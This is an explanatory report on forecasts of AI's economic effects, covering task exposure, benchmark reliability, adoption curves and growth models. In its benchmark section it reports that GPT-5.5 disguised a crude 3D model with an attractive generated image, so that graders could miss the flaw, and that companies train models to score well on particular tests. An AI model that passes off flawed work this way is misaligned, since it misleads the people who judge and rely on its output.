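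The freelance projects show how much reliability matters. They are worth about $580 each on average. Claude Fable 5 succeeds on only 15.8 percent of them, so if a client spent the full $150 on every project and threw away the failures, each usable result would cost about $950. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3 percent, the same budget would give a usable result for about $360, making AI cheaper than a professional instead of more expensive. These figures leave out the cost of inspecting every result, and many attempts probably did not reach the $150 limit.

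Nobody has repeated Svanberg and colleagues' study for language models at 2026 prices, as far as the published forecasts show. A 50 percent share seems reasonable for text work, but it rests on Aghion and Bunel's assumption about falling costs, and no one has counted the tasks that firms would find worth automating.

### Physical work

Scores based on language models count most physical tasks as unexposed, so a roofer's score would stay close to zero even if robots became good at roofing.

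The distinction has become less clear, since language models can now control machines. In RoboDojo, a simulated test, a model directs two robot arms. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent, according to Hinchcliffe. Both are general-purpose models that office workers also use, so an improvement that makes AI better at payroll may also make it better at handling objects.

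A simulation leaves out the conditions that make physical work hard and expensive, such as a wet roof or a part that doesn't fit. An employer also has to buy the robot, install it and keep people safe around it, and those costs don't fall when tokens get cheaper. The 23 percent figure from computer vision is a poor guide to chatbots but may be a better one for robots, because vision systems also needed equipment and custom work.

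By a rough calculation, if robots became able to help with physical tasks that make up a further tenth of the economy's work, they would add 0.33 percent to TFP over ten years, using Acemoglu's other inputs. If firms used robots for half of that work and saved 29 percent of its cost, the gain would be 1.45 percent, more than twice his total estimate for AI.

Physical occupations also include text work that AI can already do. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate was highest, at 69 percent, on the text tasks of people who install, maintain and repair equipment, and lowest, at just under 50 percent, on legal text tasks. AI may therefore help a repair technician write reports more reliably than it helps a lawyer with text tasks, although lawyers have the higher exposure score.

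### Rerunning the growth formula

The growth formula shows how much these changes could matter. Suppose half of all work is exposed, firms find half of that worth doing with AI, and AI cuts its cost by 29 percent:

TFP gain = 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.29 = 7.25 percent

That is about 0.7 percentage points a year for ten years, and the total is eleven times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. The table changes one input at a time.

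| Inputs | Share of work exposed | Share of exposed work done with AI | Cost saving | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Higher exposure only | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Higher profitability only | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Higher saving only | 20% | 23% | 29% | 1.3% |
| All three | 50% | 50% | 29% | 7.25% |

No single change raises the gain above 2 percent, but the three multiply one another.

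The exposed share depends least on new technology. Much of the increase from 20 to 50 percent comes from interpreting the 2023 ratings differently, as Penn Wharton did to get 40 percent.

The boldest assumption is the cost saving, which is twice Acemoglu's. It means that AI cuts the labour needed for each task by about 54 percent, even after counting the work of checking the result. That is roughly what programmers saved in the experiment he left out, and nearly four times the time saved in customer service. Newer AI should save more than the systems in those experiments, but few studies have measured how much more.

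Hulten's theorem still works fairly well for a change of this size. Even if customers bought no more of the cheaper work relative to everything else, total costs would fall by 7.25 percent and the same labour and capital would produce 7.8 percent more. The gap between those two figures is far smaller than the uncertainty about the inputs to the estimate.

If firms invest enough for capital to keep pace with output, GDP would be close to 13 percent higher after ten years. CBO's allowance for AI makes the economy about 1 percent larger over a similar period. The illustration also assumes that firms are using AI for a quarter of the economy's work by the end of the ten years, which depends on adoption as well as on what AI can do.

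### Whether better AI means more output

Sceptics object that AI's benchmark scores have risen much faster than its effect on the economy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons for the gap. Benchmark designers usually want to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with workers, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. AI companies also sometimes train their models to do well on a particular test.

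Hong and colleagues tested AI on work that Epoch's staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they expect of people. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of its requirements may save a colleague some time, but someone still has to finish it.

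AI tends to be weak at tasks with no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for coding and mathematics but is harder where success is slow to confirm or difficult to define. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is based on the same idea.

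Benchmarks also cover little of the economy. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations, finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions across 29 current benchmarks. These include 29 of 36 computing occupations but only 9 of 62 in education. Rapid progress on these tests is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can do teachers' work.

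Even a realistic test can be graded wrongly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model but presented it with an attractive picture from an image generator, so a judge could discover the problem only by opening the design file. Employers who rely on AI to check AI could also accept work that people would reject.

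METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a piece of AI software run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a 45 percent time saving over a model that was already useful. The task was narrow and had a clear measure of success, so the gain would probably be smaller in jobs that involve many meetings and disputes.

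In the ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers judged AI's work on ordinary tasks from their own occupations and also found steady improvement. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they warn that the tasks in these benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

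Freelance work is a good place to look for an effect because clients there buy the kind of project in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found in November 2026 that demand is shifting between types of work as AI use grows. Projects that involve AI have larger budgets and more hours. Clients are evidently responding to what AI can do, but a change in what they buy doesn't show how much more they get for their money.

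Better AI almost certainly raises output by less than its test scores suggest, but a forecaster who holds its abilities at the 2023 level assumes that later progress adds nothing. A forecaster could cautiously allow for that progress by moving each input only halfway from Acemoglu's value to the one in the illustration. With 35 percent of work exposed, 36.5 percent of that done with AI and a saving of 21.7 percent, the TFP gain is 2.8 percent over ten years, still more than four times his estimate.

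## How fast adoption is assumed to be, and how fast it has been

The 7.25 percent gain calculated from the larger inputs depends on firms using AI for a quarter of the economy's work within ten years. If they took twenty years, the total gain would be the same but the ten-year forecast would be much lower. Forecasters therefore have to assume a speed of adoption, and they usually base it on how quickly earlier technologies spread.

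### The S-shaped curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly while few people know what it is good for, then quickly as prices fall and firms copy their competitors, and slowly again when mostly reluctant users remain. On a graph, the share of users over time looks like a stretched S. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function:

adoption = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint)))

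The ceiling of the adoption curve is the share that will eventually adopt, the midpoint is the year by which half of that share has adopted, and the speed determines how steep the curve is.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model combines the adoption histories of four technologies, each dated from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the Netscape web browser in 1995, Amazon's cloud storage in 2006 and the iPhone in 2007. It dates generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. Ten years after the first product, 40 to 50 percent of workers were typically using the technology at work, and adoption then slowed sharply. If AI follows this pattern, it will be almost fully part of production by about 2040. The OECD's forecast uses the histories of electricity, computers and mobile phones in a similar way.

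The four adoption histories measure different things. For PCs and the internet, Penn Wharton uses the share of workers who use them. For cloud computing, it uses the share of employees whose firm uses the cloud at all, and for smartphones, the share of job advertisements in industries where at least 2 percent of advertisements mention them. Penn Wharton then treats the combined curve as the share of profitable tasks that firms do with AI. A firm that moves one set of files to the cloud can count as a full adopter, so the curve is probably higher than the share of work done with these technologies.

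To see how much the midpoint of adoption matters, suppose AI will eventually raise TFP by 5 percent and adoption takes 11 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling (a speed of 0.4).

| | Midpoint in 2031 | Midpoint in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eventual adoption reached by 2026 | 12% | 2% |
| Share reached by 2036 | 88% | 50% |
| Share reached by 2046 | 99.8% | 98% |
| TFP gain, 2026–36 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
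| TFP gain, 2036–46 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Eventual TFP gain | 5% | 5% |

Delaying the midpoint of adoption by five years cuts the ten-year gain by more than a third, from 0.38 to 0.24 percentage points a year, but leaves the eventual gain unchanged. Forecasters who agree on the eventual gain can therefore publish very different ten-year figures if they assume different speeds of adoption.

### Firms that use AI

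Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the latest figure is 25.0 percent, and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months. Six months earlier, firms had predicted that the current rate would be only 22.7 percent. Their predictions used to be closer. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the rate at the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026).

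The series has a large break because the bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to 10 percent in September 2025. It then asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17 percent, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The 25 percent probably includes answers to the newest question.

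These changes make it hard to check the OECD's forecast that 30 to about 60 percent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. The Census Bureau's old question was closer to that definition than its current one, so the 25 percent figure does not show that the United States has almost reached the bottom of the OECD's range eight years early.

Big firms use AI more than small ones. In the surveys up to early October 2026, Willison's averages are 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1 percent for those with five to nine. This is one reason published adoption rates differ so much. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares a Census figure of 18 percent with an Atlanta Fed figure of 78 percent, both from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a 40,000-person bank, while the Atlanta Fed weights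 firms by their number of employees.

Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to show that 57 percent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

### Workers who use it

More people use AI at work than the number of firms using it suggests, partly because large firms employ more of these people and partly because some people use it without their employer having decided to adopt it. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45, 23 and 10 percent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share of AI users who use it daily rose from 22 to 30 percent.

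The Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey modelled on the official labour force survey, asks only about generative AI. Use at work rose from 33 percent of workers in August 2024 to 41 percent in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Generative AI therefore reached in three years a level that took earlier technologies about ten. This comparison slightly favours generative AI, because Penn Wharton used a lower count from the same survey, 26.4 percent for late 2024, but the number of users is still higher than it was for earlier technologies at the same stage.

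The early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about its ceiling, so a curve fitted to the new data can't reliably predict where adoption will level off. Gallup's two figures for daily use, 10 and 16 percent, fit a curve that levels off at 100 percent of employees and reaches its midpoint in late 2029. A curve that levels off at 50 percent and reaches its midpoint in late 2027 fits them equally well. By 2036, 98 percent of employees use AI every day on the first curve, and 50 percent do on the second. Forecasters therefore borrow the shape from older technologies, which means assuming that AI will spread as those technologies did.

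### Hours and tasks

A growth forecast needs the share of work done with AI, and surveys seldom measure it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Somebody used AI in 69 percent of the firms. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Executives are not typical employees, so the figure is only a rough guide to everyone else.

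Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, have the most detailed evidence on adoption by task. In four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important activities listed in O\*NET for their occupation. Workers ticked the activities that were part of their job, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. This gives an adoption rate for each task, meaning the share of people doing the task who regularly use AI for it.

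Exposure scores account for 5 to 53 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations and 7 to 44 percent of the variation between tasks, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative work has high exposure but relatively low adoption. Bick and colleagues suggest this may be because clerical workers have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. Jobs where adoption is higher than the scores predict tend to give workers a lot of freedom over how they work.

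Adoption is also partial. More than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only one in six, and no task has a usage rate above 70 percent. People with the same job and tasks often differ in whether they use AI, and an exposure score cannot predict this because it gives them all the same value. The usage rates can also count a clerk who uses AI for one time sheet in ten the same as one who uses it for all of them, so they are higher than the share of work done with AI.

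Forecasters who apply a single adoption rate to all exposed work will overestimate AI use in payroll offices over the next few years, and perhaps underestimate it among managers. The shortfall in payroll offices may not last. Workers who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs include a task where AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues think learning the tool takes a one-time effort, after which people use it for more tasks. If so, current users could quickly expand their use.

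### The productivity J-curve

Even when firms adopt AI quickly, the gain may take years to appear in official statistics, and productivity may fall first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Sytsma (2025) explains in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* that the cause is partly an accounting problem. Statisticians count a company's spending on a new factory as investment, but they mostly count its spending on redesigning procedures and retraining staff to use AI as a running cost.

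Suppose a payroll company's 100 employees process 100,000 payslips a month. For a year, ten of them instead connect AI to clients' records and rewrite the company's procedures. Output falls to 90,000 payslips a month and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although those ten people have built something valuable. The next year, all 100 process payslips again and complete 108,000 a month. Measured productivity rises by 20 percent, although the company is only 8 percent more productive than it was at the start.

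Electricity and computers also took decades to speed up productivity growth. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. The cost of computing was falling steadily by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came about fifty years later, according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. There is some direct evidence of a delay with AI too. Goldschlag describes a study of US manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), in which labour productivity fell in the short term after firms adopted AI and then grew.

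The J-curve is plausible but hard to disprove while it is happening, because a country in the dip has the same weak productivity figures as one where AI does not work. To tell them apart, statisticians would have to measure what firms spend on reorganising. The Census Bureau's annual economic survey for 2025 includes a question on AI expenses, but in mid-2026 the latest results available were for 2023.

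### Does AI already show in US productivity?

American labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the economist Philip Luck argues that most of the speed-up comes from changes in staffing. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. This raises output per hour only until the surplus is gone. Optimists instead see the speed-up as an early return on new technology.

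Luck offers three kinds of evidence. First, output has grown about as fast as before while hours have grown much more slowly. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Second, a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. Third, none of six measures of AI exposure predicts in which industries hours growth slowed or productivity sped up, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept does predict where hours growth slowed.

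Sytsma finds that capital per hour of work contributed about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2023, up from 0.3 in the 2010s, while Luck finds that growth in capital slowed. Both can be right, because capital per hour rises faster when growth in hours slows more than growth in capital. Sytsma also finds only a modest improvement in TFP, the part of productivity that would best reflect a new technology.

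The recorded use of AI also looks too small to explain the pickup. If every American worker used AI for 1.5 hours a week, and that work would have taken 27 percent less time than without AI, the average saving in the two experiments Acemoglu used, the time saved would be about 1.4 percent of a 40-hour week. By comparison, productivity growth 1.1 percentage points a year above its old rate adds up to more than 3 percent over three years.

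Luck makes a strong case that there was no AI boom before 2025, but his evidence is of little use for judging forecasts for later years. His industry data end in 2024, when few firms used AI. In Penn Wharton's model, AI adds only 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, so even a forecaster who expects large gains by 2032 would expect almost no effect in Luck's data.

The dispute matters for the federal budget because, by CBO's rule of thumb, a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves the deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO's allowance for AI is worth about that much, and the five-year delay in the example above would cost about $400 billion. Luck's higher figure, $2.2 trillion, is the extra borrowing if the whole labour-driven part of the recent acceleration disappears, so most of it reflects the risk of mistaking a temporary pickup for a trend,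 not the risk of overrating AI. Baily and colleagues also note that past growth already includes the gains from earlier digital technology. If those gains are fading, generative AI has to replace them before it adds anything to the trend.

### Whether adoption has to be gradual

Most arguments for gradual adoption concern obstacles outside the technology itself. Baily and colleagues list regulation, skill shortages, the cost of adoption and the need to reorganise. They also cite research that earlier AI spread mainly among firms that were digital from their founding and had little to reorganise. Bick and colleagues found low use of AI in some work involving care or safety, where somebody is liable for mistakes. Employers face a similar problem in payroll, where they are still responsible if AI files the wrong tax return. Gallup found that only 26 percent of employees say their organisation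 has communicated a clear plan for AI. In organisations that use AI, 14 percent of employees strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done.

The counterargument is that the historical curves describe technologies that each buyer had to install. A factory that bought an electric motor in 1900 kept that motor, but an employer that pays for an AI service can move to the next model within days, often in the same chat window. Gains can therefore come from better models as well as wider adoption. If firms use AI for 10 percent of the economy's work and save 15 percent on it, the gain is 1.5 percent. Raising adoption to 12 percent of work would increase the gain to 1.8 percent. If a better model instead raised the saving to 20 percent, the gain would be 2 percent with no new adopters. Penn Wharton assumes the labour saving will grow from 25 to 40 percent, but over decades.

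Employers may also need to reorganise less for AI agents than for earlier software, because agents can work in the programs an employer already has. But even with a better model, managers still have to decide what an agent can access, what it may do without approval and how its results are checked.

The evidence so far suggests that the number of AI users has grown faster than historical adoption curves, while the amount of work done with AI is still small. Gradual adoption is a reasonable assumption for the next two or three years, but a much less safe one for the second half of a ten-year forecast, when many light users could become heavy users without the delays of first adoption.

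### Evidence that would decide it

Following the same firms through several model releases would provide the most useful evidence. If gains are limited mainly by how fast firms reorganise, they should depend mostly on how long ago a firm adopted AI, and a new model should make little immediate difference. If they are limited mainly by what the models can do, time savings and the number of tasks done with AI should rise within months of a major release, at recent and early adopters alike. Repeating a survey like that of Bick and colleagues with the same workers, including questions about hours, could test this.

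Small firms rarely have staff to redesign procedures, so they should gain most from AI that needs little redesign. Lichtenberg reports that growth in adoption has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees, which so far favours the view that adoption will be gradual.

Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will also help test the gradual forecasts, because they cover the first years when many firms used capable models. If output grows faster in software, finance and professional services, as it did across the economy in the late 1990s, and hours worked do not fall, those forecasts are probably too low. If output per hour rises in these industries only because firms employ fewer people, economists will have to work out whether AI replaced those workers or the firms no longer needed them for other reasons.

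## Forecasts that start from what AI will be able to do

The range of work AI can do keeps growing while firms adopt it. An exposure forecast fixes that range at a share of all work, such as 20 or 50 percent. A capability-based forecast starts from a capability trajectory, the path of what AI can do over time, and calculates how output and wages change as machines take over more tasks. Some also include feedback, in which extra output pays for more computers and research, which make AI more capable. Their results range from almost no change in growth to growth of more than 20 percent a year.

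### Why the last tasks matter most

Bottlenecks can limit a whole economy as well as one person's job. If AI designed buildings for free, builders would still need people to lay the pipes. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace one kind of work with another. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the price of design relative to plumbing leads builders to use only about 5 percent more design per unit of plumbing. If it is zero, they use the two in fixed proportions, however cheap design becomes. The elasticity hardly matters for the small changes that Hulten's theorem covers, but it matters a great deal if AI takes over much of the economy's work.

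Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for an extreme case, in which machines do some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost:

output multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks made free))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

The formula weights each task by its share of total costs. When the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so making half of all tasks free only doubles output, and making nine tenths free multiplies it by ten. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

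By the same arithmetic, growth can be slow at first and much faster later, even if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace. Suppose AI makes another tenth of all tasks free every five years. The first tenth raises output by 11 percent, or about 2 percent a year. Going from 40 to 50 percent of tasks raises it by 20 percent, or nearly 4 percent a year. Going from 80 to 90 percent doubles output, which is 15 percent a year. Growth speeds up because each new tenth is a larger share of the tasks still limiting output.

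The formula assumes that the people and machines working on the remaining tasks stay the same. If everyone whose work became free moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, making half of all tasks free would quadruple output, and making nine tenths free would multiply it by 100. How easily an office worker can become a plumber or a nurse therefore matters about as much as the elasticity.

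### Letting machines take over more tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in O\*NET and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily, as computing power has. Korinek and Suh don't need to add new tasks to the model, because they treat a new job as a new combination of old elements. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, combines deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result.

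The elasticity is 0.5, and machines do 61 percent of tasks at the start. The four scenarios differ in how complex the remaining tasks are.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
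| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in both AGI scenarios. The difference depends on whether human tasks are assumed to have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually reach it. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, people keep the work that only they can do, though wages can still collapse if machines take over the rest too quickly. Nobody has measured how complex human tasks are in this sense. Korinek and Suh took the 5-year and 20-year figures from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

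The 18 percent growth rate assumes that once machines do everything, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. The calculation subtracts 10 cents for wear and 4 cents for people's preference for spending now, then halves the result because people want to spread consumption over time. If a dollar of capital produced 30 cents, growth would be 8 percent. "About ten times faster than today" is therefore an illustration, because the size of the speed-up depends on how productive machines would be in an economy nobody has seen.

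*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which AI capability depends on investment instead of being assumed to rise steadily. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Some of this compute trains AI, and more training lets AI do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. Their output adds to the economy, and some of it pays for more chips and research. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time.

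Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that with GATE's default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. They then included investors' uncertainty, companies' tendency to underinvest in research that benefits others, and workers' inability to move to new tasks in the model. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

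Most of the difference between these figures and the bottleneck arithmetic comes from how fast tasks are automated. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. At that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 73 percent more output when 30 percent of tasks become free. Output then grows 20 percent a year if the automation takes three years, and under 2 percent a year if it takes thirty. GATE automates tasks quickly because investors can build digital workers much faster than a population grows, and because the model assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate any task.

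By default, the model predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho see the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they cannot say which missing factor explains it. *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI article that introduced the model, advises against treating its results as precise predictions.

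### When AI speeds up research

Neither Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel included AI's effect on research in their estimates, although faster discovery can raise the growth rate. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), this effect on growth matters more in the long run than a one-time gain. A one-time gain of 5 percent and an extra half a percentage point of growth a year raise output by about the same amount after ten years. After thirty years, the one-time gain still adds 5 percent to output, while the faster growth adds 16 percent.

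Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) model growth when machines take over tasks in research as well as in ordinary production. The modeller chooses how fast the share of automated tasks rises in each. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, bottlenecks can keep growth moderate in this model, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. The result depends mainly on whether any essential research task still needs a person.

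Full automation matters so much because new ideas get harder to find. With the values Jones and Tonetti use in their model, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent. The number of human researchers cannot outgrow the population forever. If machines do the research, effort can grow as fast as the economy can build machines. More research then produces better machines, which increase output and fund more research.

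Jones and Tonetti let machines do more research and more production as they improve, with an elasticity of 0.3. They ran the model at two speeds:

- **AI continues past automation.** Machines improve relative to people as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- **AI makes every industry like computers.** Machines improve at the rate seen in computer manufacturing. Growth exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

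An infinite income means that the equations leave out whatever would stop it. The explosion still takes about 40 years, because people do some of the essential tasks until then. The second version also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual trend. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that an earlier draft put output 4 percent above trend by 2040 under the first version. Acemoglu's formula gives a GDP gain of about 1 percent over ten years and the OECD's gives several percent, so a forecast that starts from capability need not be much larger.

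Jones and Tonetti's caution depends on bottleneck tasks, which they call weak links, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In a critical blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

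The paper's evidence about the past is also uncertain. To estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT. They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. These numbers are preliminary, but the gap between machine and human improvement is one of the main inputs to the paper's forecast.

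### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies are the first place to look for this effect because they use their own models to develop the next ones. Outside evaluators have begun to study it, including METR, which has published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

If AI's help doubled the pace of AI progress, AI would reach in five years the capabilities that the earlier trend put ten years away. A forecast based on that trend would be too slow even if its author had measured the trend correctly.

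The size of the speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic surveyed its staff about their use of its models, but METR (2026) judged in May that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

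Weak links apply to AI research too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers whether work other than coding could be a bottleneck at Anthropic. His analysis is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If non-coding work takes half of researchers' time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding can at most double their output. Faster progress could continue only if AI also took over choosing experiments and interpreting results.

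Faster AI research doesn't automatically speed up medicine or engineering, where researchers also need laboratories, trials and materials. GATE includes research on chips and algorithms but not on other technologies, so it leaves out the research through which AI might have its most lasting effect on growth.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

A survey can show what experts believe about AI's abilities and their economic effects without relying on one model. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked people how likely each was and what economic effects it would have. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely employers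 would use it.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | US GDP growth a year, 2045–49, all things considered | Same, after rapid AI progress | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, after rapid AI progress |
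|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent. They expected growth to stay near its present rate because technologies spread slowly, the population is ageing, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Rapid progress would add one percentage point to their growth forecast, ten times CBO's allowance for AI but a small fraction of what Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios produce. They also expected AI to cause the loss of about 10 million jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The 3.5 percent growth forecast is very uncertain, as the median economist put the likely range at 1 to 7 percent.

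Different assumptions about adoption explain part of the gap between the survey and the models. The surveyed economists expected workers to use generative AI for 10 percent of working hours in 2030, or 24 percent if AI progressed rapidly. Korinek and Suh instead assume that firms use machines for a task as soon as doing so is profitable.

The forecasts differed mainly because economists disagreed about AI's economic effects rather than its capabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that disagreement about capabilities accounts for only 5.2 percent of the variation in the forecasts. Two economists can agree that AI will outperform people at most tasks by 2030 but disagree about growth because they differ over bottlenecks, adoption and politics. Better tests of AI would therefore settle less of the dispute than one might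 expect.

Karger and colleagues also asked which occupations would grow by 2030 and compared the answers with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. They found no relationship overall, although economists expected clerks to lose jobs and care workers to gain them. Each respondent ranked only ten of 43 occupational groups, so the comparison could easily miss a weak relationship.

### Whose forecasts to trust

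Nobody can yet check the survey's growth forecasts, because the earliest cover the period to 2030. The economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters, expecting growth of 2.5 percent a year for 2025–29. That was higher than eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared, including CBO's. Only the White House budget office expected more, at 2.8 percent.

The groups differed only modestly on how fast AI will progress. Superforecasters gave slow progress a 45 percent chance and rapid progress 12.6 percent, while economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The public gave rapid progress a slightly higher chance, 18.1 percent. Individuals differed much more, and even the middle half of the AI experts gave slow progress anywhere from a 16.5 to a 60 percent chance.

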